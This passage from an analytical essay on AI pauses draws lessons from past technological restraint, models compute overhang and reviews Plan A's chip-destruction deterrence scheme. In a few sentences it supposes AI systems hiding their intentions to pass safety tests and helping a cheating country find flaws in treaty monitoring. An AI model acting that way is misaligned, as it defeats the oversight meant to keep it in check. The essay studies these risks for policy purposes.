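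*Mirror life*, a more recent concern, would consist of organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. Immune systems might not recognise mirror bacteria, and few natural predators could digest them, so an escape could devastate people, animals and crops. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards creating mirror cells, urged colleagues not to build such cells and funders not to pay for the work. They supported continued research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good medicines. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so the restraint has not yet been seriously tested.

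### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and has no end date, prohibits countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments suspected the truth but lacked firm evidence until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

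The treaty gave no international body the job of inspecting laboratories. Outside nuclear arms control, only two major agreements since the Second World War have required verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They cover chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe, and countries have since abandoned the second. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses the biological convention to argue that agreements on military AI may add little security without credible verification. The Soviet programme supports that view. Still, most countries that could have built biological weapons chose not to, so the ban may have done some good even without inspectors.

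Biological weapons were also relatively easy to give up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with earlier arms control, describes them as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional weapons. A superpower still violated the ban on them for almost two decades. A secret AI project would be easier to find if governments had first moved large groups of chips into monitored data centres, as *The Closing Window* (2026) envisages. But the incentive to run one would be much stronger than the incentive to run a secret biological weapons programme.

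### Nuclear power

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power plants without ever banning them. The number of working American reactors rose from about 20 in 1970 to 112 in 1990 and has not been higher since. The nuclear part of Jeffrey Heninger's case study series *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) identifies only two completed reactors whose construction began after 1978. Work on these two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, started in 2013.

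Nuclear plants had become much slower and more expensive to build. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American companies needed 40 to 60 months to build the plants they finished in the 1960s, but by the late 1970s they often needed 150 to 200 months for reactors of the same kind. After adjusting for inflation, costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where a reactor core partly melted.

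These are *overnight* costs, which leave out interest, as if the builder had finished the plant in a single night. The full cost rose even more. If a company borrows in equal instalments over T years at an interest rate i, its debt at the end exceeds the overnight cost by a factor of

(e^(iT) − 1) / (iT).

At an illustrative rate of 8 percent, the factor is 1.23 for a five-year project and 1.93 for a 15-year one. The extra ten years would raise the total by 57 percent, even if the builder used no more concrete or labour.

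AI Impacts attributes most of the increase in nuclear power's cost to safety regulation. Local protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and similar campaigns grew into national organisations. They never won a national ban, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its rules. Rule changes during construction were especially damaging. AI Impacts cannot tell whether activists deliberately made nuclear power too expensive or whether the commission had no incentive to get plants built.

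High costs then slowed the technology's development. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity reduced the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant percentage, as Korzekwa (2023) notes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*. When companies built fewer plants, they had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, which made the next plant harder to justify. A rule that limits only the use of a technology can therefore also slow its development.

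Economic conditions, as well as regulation, slowed the growth of nuclear power in the United States. Utilities had ordered most of their reactors by 1974. They were cancelling many of them years before the Three Mile Island accident, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had forecast and borrowing had become expensive. The accident made the slowdown worse.

Costs rose more slowly in some countries. France completed its main series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, with only modest cost increases. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries and found widely varying trends. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, object that overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction,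 are misleading. They also accuse Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking and of including early demonstration reactors that distort the trend. Interest does matter, but adding it would widen the gap between the slow American projects and the faster French ones, which strengthens the evidence that national policy affected costs.

To estimate what Americans gave up, AI Impacts imagines that the United States could build reactors as cheaply as South Korea. Pielke's site puts South Korean costs at $2,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, against nearly $10,000 for Vogtle 3. AI Impacts assumes a fourfold difference and starts from a price of $150 per megawatt-hour for new American nuclear electricity. Construction accounts for about 80 percent of this, or $120. Cutting that part to a quarter leaves $30, and adding the other $30 gives $60. AI Impacts then assumes that nuclear power would cost $20 less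 than coal and about the same as natural gas. If it replaced coal for a fifth of the 4 billion megawatt-hours that the country uses each year, the saving would be

0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year.

The effect on health would be larger. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (a million megawatt-hours), mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power causes 0.03. Replacing 800 terawatt-hours of coal would prevent about 20,000 early deaths and $30 billion in climate damage a year. Replacing gas would prevent only about 2,000 deaths and $20 billion in climate damage, and electricity bills would hardly change.

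The gas comparison has become more relevant, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 percent in 2010 to 20 percent in 2022. Wind and large solar farms are now alternatives too, at $26 to $54 per megawatt-hour in the figures AI Impacts uses. That is less than the hypothetical $60 for nuclear power, but it excludes the cost of backup for dark or windless days. Noahpinion's *Let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that solar power and batteries have improved so much that nuclear power's moment has passed. Most of the loss probably came in earlier decades, when coal was the main alternative.

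Italy and Germany both chose to give up nuclear power. Italians voted against it in a 1987 referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, 94 percent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany's government responded to Fukushima by deciding to close every plant, and the last shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half of Germany's plants cost $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, while the benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste was worth $0.2 billion a year. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation at Fukushima, so the political response to a frightening accident can do more harm than the accident itself.

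Other countries kept building reactors. China accounts for half of the world's recent new reactors and will probably overtake the United States as the largest producer of nuclear power by 2035, according to McKinsey's *Nuclear power*. Worldwide, though, new plants had barely kept pace with closures, according to Crooked Timber (2023). Some of the restraint is now ending. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and technology companies are investing in reactors to power their data centres.

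### Geoengineering, vaccine trials and modified crops

*Geoengineering* means deliberately changing the planet's environment to counteract global warming. The most discussed method is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. No country has tried it, although AI Impacts estimates its direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and its worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

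Scientists did much of the restraining. Until 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on the subject, because most considered it taboo. Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning atmospheric chemist, then published a paper on it, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Outdoor research remained rare, since most climate scientists opposed it and campaigners fought individual experiments. AI Impacts found two attempts to test the method outdoors between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) describes a related experiment, with sea-salt mist, that a city council shut down. Korzekwa points out that opponents say nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that could show it.

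This restraint has begun to weaken. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons carrying small amounts of sulphur dioxide in Mexico without asking permission, and the Mexican government announced a ban in response. In 2025 a British government agency announced funding for small outdoor experiments. The European Union remains cautious about reflecting sunlight but encourages removing carbon from the air, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025).

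The trillion-dollar estimate exaggerates how tempting the technology has been. Most of the benefits would come in the future and be spread across the whole world. AI Impacts expects a large country acting alone to gain only about $10 billion a year. Some people doubt it would be beneficial at all. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* questions even researching it, partly because its author thinks climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies.

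*Human challenge trials* give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which can show within about two months whether the vaccine works. Scandals over unethical research, including hepatitis experiments on disabled children, led the US Congress to pass a law in 1974 that set up review boards for studies on people. A board can become infamous for approving a harmful trial but gets little credit for approving a successful one, which AI Impacts thinks makes boards overly cautious.

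In 2020, 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19. The first trial, in the United Kingdom, was just starting to infect volunteers in early 2021 (Coons, 2021, *United Kingdom Begins First COVID-19 Human Challenge Study*). Regulators had already approved several vaccines by then. Public opinion was probably not the main obstacle, since *Study Results Show Public Support for Alternative Vaccine Design* reports broad support for faster trial designs in a survey across several countries.

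AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials could have delivered COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner. It spreads the pandemic's total US toll, $10 trillion to $22 trillion and 1.1 million to 1.4 million deaths, evenly over 25 months, so two months account for $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and roughly 100,000 deaths. A second method, which compares death rates before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 deaths.

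Both results assume that scientists could have finished preparing by July 2020. But AI Impacts reports that preparation takes at least eight months and usually 12 to 18. Eight months from March 2020 would have been November, when Pfizer's ordinary trial produced its results. A challenge trial might therefore have saved no time unless researchers had prepared before the pandemic or skipped some precautions. A study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*, however, estimates a gain of one to eight months.

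Genetically modified crops met the strongest resistance in Europe. The European Union approved almost no new ones between 1998 and 2004, and its farmers still grow only one kind commercially, a type of maize. Many Europeans feared for their health and for wildlife, although most scientists consider the food safe. European farmers gave up some protection against pests, but shoppers noticed little because other food was plentiful, and livestock farms kept importing modified soya as feed. Farmers in North and South America planted modified crops on a huge scale. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to loosen the rules for many gene-edited plants.

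### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Maas's examples include a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed Japan from 1603 to 1868. The popular version of this story comes from Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers, and armies won major battles with them. Perrin argued that Japan's rulers then went back to swords, partly because guns let a peasant kill a trained samurai.

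Historians dispute the idea that Japan's shoguns banned guns. The shoguns controlled gunmaking and restricted who could own guns, but samurai armies kept them in their armouries. The historian David Howell has described how farmers also owned many guns and used them to protect their crops from animals.

Gun technology in Japan did stagnate, but the country fought hardly any wars between 1638 and the 1850s, so it had little reason to improve its weapons. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers rushed to buy modern arms. The case is better evidence that weapons development slows when rivalry disappears than that a ban can hold while rivals compete.

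### What the cases can show about AI

Critics object that people picked these cases after knowing how they turned out. AI Impacts searched for technologies that seemed to fit its definition, which can show that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Measuring the success rate would require a list of tempting technologies drawn up in advance. Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction, because people remember the weapons that exist and forget the ones that nobody built. Few people, for example, have heard of the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody can say which bias is larger without a fair sample.

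Some technologies may also have been less attractive at the time than they look in hindsight. Maas suggests that electric cars lost popularity in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. The short range of early batteries seems at least as good an explanation. Maas acknowledges that motives are hard to untangle. He calls the essay an initial primer in *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, a version for an online forum.

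Korzekwa's biggest doubt about the AI Impacts cases is whether anyone could have captured the benefits of the technologies. Cleaner air from nuclear power helps everyone, but the company that builds the plant cannot charge for it. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they have more to lose from holding back.

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argues that nobody can prevent a technology that offers an overwhelming economic or military advantage. In a post that Drago quotes in *Technocalvinism*, the company says societies could restrain nuclear power because coal and gas do much the same job. Nuclear weapons, it says, had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Drago replies that this claim is unfalsifiable, since Mechanize can always say that whatever societies gave up was not decisive. He also notes that governments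 can create substitutes, as they did by subsidising renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels.

The claim is easier to test if it applies only to advantages that people recognised at the time, such as nuclear weapons after 1945. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites one lesson that researchers draw from this failure, which is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead. However, Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which were abandoned. Many of those countries could rely on an ally's weapons, and no great power has given up its nuclear weapons. Agreements and pressure therefore seem better at keeping a decisive technology from spreading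 than at stopping the leaders, which a pause in frontier AI would have to do.

Frontier AI shares some of the features that made restraint easier in the past:

| What made restraint easier | Where it helped | Does frontier AI share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Large equipment that is hard to hide | Nuclear power | Yes, while the best models need many advanced chips |
| Few people or countries have to agree | Recombinant DNA, mirror life | Partly: the United States and China lead, but others can follow |
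| Public fear | Nuclear power, modified crops in Europe | Increasingly |
| Good substitutes | Nuclear power, heritable gene editing | Only for some uses |
| No product close to sale | Recombinant DNA, mirror life | No |
| Little military value | Biological weapons | No |
| A clear line between allowed and forbidden work | Human cloning | Not yet |

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) gives a similar list of conditions for arms control, which tends to work when the rules are clear, a weapon seems more horrible than useful, countries can check compliance, and only a few countries need to take part. It concludes that broad bans on AI are unlikely to succeed because AI has so many uses, but that bans on particular military uses might.

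Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that governments can track. They would apply less well to algorithms, which are easy to copy. MIRI's draft treaty notes that US export rules held back private use of cryptography until 1996. However, the encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991.

AI is also at a later stage than most of these technologies were when people restrained them. The taboo on geoengineering worked in a small field with few careers at stake, and Korzekwa doubts that a taboo would work in AI research. Maas adds that developers find it easier to abandon a project when it earns nothing until it is finished. AI companies earn money from each new model, which helps pay for the next.

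Medicine may offer a closer comparison than nuclear power, because its regulators oversee research as well as finished products. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Korzekwa's summary makes this point about drug development. A similar rule for AI would take effect during training, before release. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed with AI that might kill everyone until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. He is pessimistic about regulation within a single country, but less so about international limits. The vaccine trials suggest that such a regulator can resist strong commercial pressure, but may also block useful work if it is blamed only for what it allows.

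Partly holding back a technology may help less with AI than with nuclear power. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a country that builds half as many avoids about half the danger. But Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, it would not be enough for some countries to hold back while others continue, as happened when the United States nearly stopped building nuclear plants and France and China carried on.

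## What happens when a pause ends

A two-year pause delays later milestones by two years only if development then continues at its old speed. Companies might catch up quickly, using chips and ideas that accumulated during the pause. Or investors and researchers might leave the field, so that development barely restarts. A quick catch-up would fit the most dangerous stage of development into less time. If development barely restarted, people would avoid the risks of AI but also miss its benefits.

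### Resuming or catching up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simplified models. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, so a one-year pause delays transformative AI by a year. In the other, hardware and knowledge keep improving during the pause and companies soon catch up with that trend, so little of the delay remains. The unused chips and ideas that let them catch up are called an *overhang*. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between, but does not know where.

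How quickly a paused company could catch up depends partly on how much AI progress comes from compute alone. Suppose a company in 2018 had trained a model with as much compute as OpenAI later used for GPT-4. If the model would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, more compute accounts for most of the progress, and a paused company with enough chips could catch up almost at once. If it would have been much worse, a paused company would also need better methods and more practice. Practice probably matters, because a huge training run goes better for a company that has already completed one a tenth of the size. A paused company would also miss the revenue, recruits and data that new models bring in.

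Suppose the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing fourfold a year through a two-year pause. When the pause ends, the world would have 4 × 4 = 16 times as much compute. If research effort rises with the square root of compute (an elasticity of 0.5, as in the earlier calculation for a tenfold cut), research would resume at four times its pace before the pause.

The pause still causes some delay. Without it, research would also have sped up, doubling its pace every year. The work W completed after t years, measured in years of work at the starting speed, would have been

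W = (2^t − 1) / ln 2.

A milestone that needs 18 months of work at the starting speed would therefore have taken about 12 months. After the pause it takes four months, so it arrives in month 28 instead of month 12. Limiting chip production during the pause changes the result, even if fourfold growth resumes afterwards:

| Growth of chips during the pause | Compute when it ends | Speed at restart | Time to the milestone after restart | Total delay |
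|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 16 times | 4 times | 4 months | 16 months |
| 1.5-fold a year | 2.25 times | 1.5 times | 9 months | 21 months |
| None | Unchanged | Unchanged | 12 months | 24 months |

The further away a milestone is, the less a pause delays it. If the supply of chips grew freely, a milestone that needs six years of work at the starting speed would arrive only eight months late, because most of that work would have happened in later years anyway, when compute was plentiful. This example doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and it assumes that companies can use all the new chips immediately.

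### The search for overhang in other technologies

There is little historical evidence that technologies catch up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of AI Impacts' own case studies. It looked for cases where an outside cause, such as war or regulation, halted steady progress, and growth then surged back to the old trend because the technology's inputs had improved in the meantime.

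Progress in the land speed record stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and private buyers could easily get jet engines after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and two years of very fast progress followed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* measures four jumps, each worth 12 to 25 years of earlier progress, though none exceeds ten years if a single straight line is fitted to the whole history. The record never quite returned to its pre-war trend, and progress soon stopped again. Few people spent much money on fast cars. If the technology had been more valuable, people might have adopted jet engines earlier, and progress might have been smoother.

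Progress in optical cables also paused and then returned to trend, but the cause was technical, as one new generation of cables needed three changes at once. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, is a better test of a deliberate pause. American industry improved during the ban, and other countries went on making alcohol. AI Impacts could not find usable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

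Interwar navies are a more disputed example of catching up after a pause. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 almost stopped the great powers from building battleships, while aircraft kept improving. After the treaty system collapsed in 1936, the United States built several times as many aircraft carriers as it had owned before the war. That might be catching up, but the war explains it at least as well. The tonnage figures are also unreliable, and no other great power's navy shows the same pattern, except possibly Italy's.

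AI Impacts says it knows of no good example of a technology fully returning to its earlier trend after a pause. It adds that a full return to the 1960s cost trend would make nuclear power a million times cheaper, and that nobody expects this to happen if regulators relaxed the rules.

AI might be an exception because its main input, computer chips, could keep improving during a pause. AI Impacts replies that AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, so a pause would reduce the demand that pays for better ones, whereas fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. This reply works best for a complete shutdown. If companies could still sell access to existing models, as under the AI Futures Project's pause, they would keep buying chips and the overhang would grow.

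The negative finding is also weaker than you might expect from several hundred graphs, because few bans have ended suddenly and completely, so there have been few chances to observe an overhang. AI may provide a small example. If the commenter gw is right about OpenAI's faster pretraining progress since February 2026, the company was catching up on accumulated ideas, though after technical failures rather than a ban.

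### Dry tinder

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a ten-year delay by treaty, would build up a very large overhang on purpose. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

Under the plan, software progress slows from about 2030 while chips accumulate. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes takeoff about five times as fast. If the treaty collapsed in 2033, after two tenfold increases, takeoff would be 5² = 25 times as fast as in 2030, and a year's progress would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, after four tenfold increases, takeoff would be 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, and a year's progress might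 take less than a day.

Unused algorithms would accumulate as well. Companies would have to publish new algorithms, including those regulators considered too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the treaty could apply all the forbidden ones at once. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to use them.

The figure of less than a day is hard to believe. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips won't produce it sooner. In addition, the fivefold rule comes from estimates for a single tenfold change, and nobody knows whether it holds for a ten-thousandfold change. But even if takeoff were only ten times as fast, a year would shrink to about five weeks, leaving governments little time to respond.

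How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the treaty. Forethought notes that if a fast takeoff was already 99 percent likely to cause extinction, speeding it up can hardly make things worse. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a fast takeoff, and the risk of extinction was only 10 percent, the stockpile could create the danger that the treaty was meant to avoid.

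*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, accepts that the extra compute could leave the world in more danger than no slowdown would. Its author would still build it, because inspectors can guard chips, while algorithms can leak to secret projects. Plentiful compute also lets companies use safer but less efficient designs, such as AI that reasons in readable text instead of strings of numbers that people cannot follow.

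### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's answer to the dry tinder problem is an arrangement for destroying the extra chips if the treaty fails. It has four parts:

1. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese forces. China builds its own in Canada, within easy reach of American forces.
2. American chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips depend on messages from the United States.
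3. A country that detects cheating stops sending messages and attacks the other's data centres. The owner destroys whatever it has to abandon, so that its rival cannot seize working chips.
4. Both countries fall back on "cold storage", smaller stocks of chips that they set aside in advance, in roughly the proportions they held before the deal.

The locations are meant to make the data centres easy for the rival to destroy. If they were further away, their owner might manage to defend them, or the rival might not bother to attack. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Plan A, lists this ability to reverse progress among the plan's four principles.

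Forethought doubts that the threat would work. A takeoff lasting days could be over before anyone noticed, and the cheating country could use millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in the monitoring. It could also smuggle out its best models before losing its data centres. The shutdown mechanism might fail if the owner had secretly disabled it. If a third power such as Europe caught up and put some of its data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

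Forethought's biggest concern is that a country might choose not to carry out the threat. Fear of retaliation deters nuclear attacks, but here it would discourage the response that the treaty depends on. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. The arrangement also covers chip factories and AI-run industry, because a cheating country could otherwise rebuild quickly. Carrying out the threat could therefore mean destroying most of both countries' physical economies.

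*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the related idea of deterrence by sabotage, arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. That argument is stronger when an attack would leave the two sides more evenly matched. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent, while their shares of cold storage are 80 and 8 percent. Carrying out the threat would reduce China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth of it. Since this would widen the American lead, the threat seems better at restraining China than at restraining the United States.

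Forethought suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy. It would also require people to trust AI with weapons during a slowdown meant to find out whether they can trust it.

The plan also needs countries willing to host data centres that would be easy to attack. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Kyle Corbitt, who cannot see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially once they heard that negotiators chose Canada because it was easy to attack. Mowshowitz thinks this would be one of the easier problems to solve if the money was good enough.

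Forethought leans towards the reverse approach, at least to begin with. Countries would stop building AI chips and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. There would be less to destroy if the agreement failed. But algorithms would leak more easily, and companies would have less compute for safer designs. Forethought's main argument is that starting with few chips keeps options open, because a country can build more later but would have to destroy very valuable property to undo a buildup. *We're not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, also includes new hardware in its ideal worldwide pause.

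### When development does not restart

Bostrom, in recent work on the best time to build superintelligence, worries that a pause might never end. Governments might present it as a short moratorium, then let it become a permanent ban or keep extending it without calling it permanent. AI Impacts gives a political reason to expect this. The coalition that won the pause would still exist when it was due to end, while the industry that opposed it would have less money and influence.

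Overhang could make governments even more reluctant to end a pause, because the longer the pause lasts, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities people expect when it ends. A requirement to prove that AI is safe could also make a pause harder to end, because a system that hides its intentions might pass every test people can devise.

A pause in nuclear testing during the Cold War ended suddenly, but a lasting partial ban followed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and within two months it exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. Two years later the three countries signed a treaty, still in force, that bans all nuclear tests except those underground.

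Even a temporary ban might cause AI to stagnate, because money and people could leave the field. AI Impacts points out that venture capital can move elsewhere quickly and that students avoid a field if they expect a ban to last for years. Investors might return soon after the ban ended, but rebuilding the workforce would take longer.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 30, 2026) takes this argument further. It argues that two forces drive AI, Moore's law (the long-run tendency of chips to hold twice as many transistors about every two years) and rising investment. Because investment depends on momentum, wolajacy argues, a pause would frighten investors and probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in funding, leaving only Moore's law. As evidence that markets are easily frightened, wolajacy cites their reaction to the recent crisis around Nvidia's chief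 executive, Jensen Huang. The essay concludes that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

If compute grows fourfold a year, it increases a hundredfold in a little over three years. If it only doubled every two years, the same increase would take 13 years. Transformative AI would still arrive, but perhaps a decade or more late.

A pause would probably hurt investors. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, one investor's estimate from May 2026, puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 28 percent in the middle case. It assumes that some rules would remain after the pause, so training would resume at half its unregulated pace. The total delay would then be longer than the pause. If a milestone were 18 months away when a one-year pause began, the remaining work would take 36 months after the pause, and the milestone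 would arrive two and a half years late.

Share prices could fall without an AI winter, though. AI companies already sell products, and a pause that let them keep serving customers would preserve much of their income. Wolajacy's two forces also don't include AI's own contribution to research, which METR thinks explains most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. The chips would still exist in a slump, and owners would sell some of the data centres cheaply to whoever still wanted to use them.

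### Rules for ending a pause

AI Impacts' argument about entrenchment concerns domestic regulation, which legislatures rarely repeal, but treaties have often collapsed early. One Plan A author estimates a 50 percent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance would reach 82 percent after 25 years. A law that lasted too long in one country would mostly let other countries take the lead, so permanent worldwide stagnation would require either an unusually durable treaty or a slump that decades of cheaper chips never reversed. A sudden restart therefore seems more likely than permanent stagnation, though a ten-year slump is easy to imagine.

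A fixed expiry date protects best against entrenchment, provided the pause ends unless legislators vote to renew it. But it also makes catching up easier, because companies know when to have their chips and training data ready. An open-ended pause can end without warning, and AI Impacts lists several ways this might happen, including a court ruling, a government's change of mind, or alarm at a foreign rival's breakthrough. Any pause therefore needs a plan from the start for releasing the backlog, whatever its official end date.

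Conditions for ending a pause protect against restarting before anyone is ready. They have to be achievable and measurable, which "until AI is proved safe" is not. A better condition might require auditors to detect most of the hidden goals that researchers had planted in test models. It would also help to name the body that decides and give it a deadline for publishing its reasons, so that governments could not extend the pause by doing nothing.

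Ending a pause gradually is the most direct way to protect against rapid catch-up. AI Impacts recommends raising a ceiling on training compute in steps instead of removing it, and in *Introducing Plan A* the United States and China raise their ceiling on capability together. In the earlier example, available compute grew 16-fold during the pause. If the ceiling started at the old level and rose eightfold a year while the stock of chips grew fourfold, research would restart at its old speed and companies would take four years to bring all the extra compute into use. Governments would have to enforce the ceiling throughout, because the unused chips would still exist. If enforcement failed early, companies could start using most of the extra compute at once.

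Limiting chip production during the pause reduces that danger but increases the risk of stagnation, since chipmakers would lose sales and might stop investing in better factories. Letting companies serve customers keeps investors interested but allows the overhang to grow. A compromise would allow customer services and slow growth in chips. In the table, chip growth of 1.5-fold a year cuts the speed at restart from 4 times to 1.5 times, and the industry still expands.

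A pause is also less likely to become permanent if a workable set of rules is ready to replace it. The US pause on gain-of-function research ended this way after three years, when case-by-case reviews replaced it. That pause was easier to replace because it covered few projects and no products for sale, but the same approach could work for AI if regulators used the pause to hire the staff and develop the tests they would need to review each new training run.

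## Slowing all technology and not only AI

A general slowdown would affect AI indirectly, through fewer researchers, slower improvement in chips and a smaller economy to pay for data centres. The delay would depend mostly on how far away transformative AI is. It could be decades if transformative AI is a century off, but a few weeks if it is a few years off.

### How far behind the world falls

Economists often describe technological progress with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues applied to algorithms. For technology as a whole it is

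dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

The growth rate of technology is δL^λ/A^β, where A is now the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. λ and β work as before, with L in place of experimental compute. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β.

That long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, but not on how many there are. Suppose the world permanently halves its research effort, which then grows as fast as before. With λ = 1, technology at first grows half as fast. But researchers also use up the easy ideas more slowly, so growth gradually returns to its old rate. The lost ground remains. In the long run A^β is half what it would have been, so A is lower by a factor of 2^(1/β). With β = 3 that factor is 1.26, and at 1 percent growth a year the world needs

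ln(1.26) / 0.01 ≈ 23 years

to make up the difference. Every distant invention arrives about 23 years late.

Ten years after the cut in research effort, the world is less than five years behind where it would have been, and after 50 years it is about 16 years behind. If research effort returned to its old path after ten years, the world would catch up, because the temporary slowdown would have created its own overhang, a stock of easy ideas that nobody had used. Half a century later, the world would be only about one year behind.

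These figures are illustrations, and they assume that the number of researchers keeps growing. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) describes how that growth could slow or stop. Over the past 80 years, the number of researchers has grown exponentially while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate, as the equation predicts. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too, and progress will slow as a result. If the number stopped growing, halving it would double the time to every later invention, so the delay would have no upper limit.

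The other possibility is that AI takes over research. Until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI systems could restore it, since a richer economy can build more of them. Davidson considers both stagnation and growth above 30 percent a year plausible by 2100. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* adds that intense regulation, or restraint because of the risks, could prevent a massive acceleration. Keeping AI from doing research could therefore affect growth much more than cutting the number of human researchers would.

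### When AI is already close

The picture is very different if transformative AI is only a few years away. As an illustration, suppose that growth in world GDP falls from 3 percent to 1 percent for five years. The economy ends up at

(1.01 / 1.03)^5 ≈ 0.91

of the size it would have reached, or about 9 percent smaller. If AI's share of spending stays the same, AI companies can also afford about 9 percent less compute. But with compute doubling every six months, they make up 9 percent in

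6 × log₂(1 / 0.907) ≈ 0.85 months.

The slump delays AI by less than a month.

The weakest assumption here is that AI's share of spending stays constant. If the slump also frightened investors into halving that share, companies would be almost seven months behind, even if their compute then went on doubling every six months. Nearly all of that delay would come from the lost investment rather than the smaller economy. A slowdown in chip design would add to the delay.

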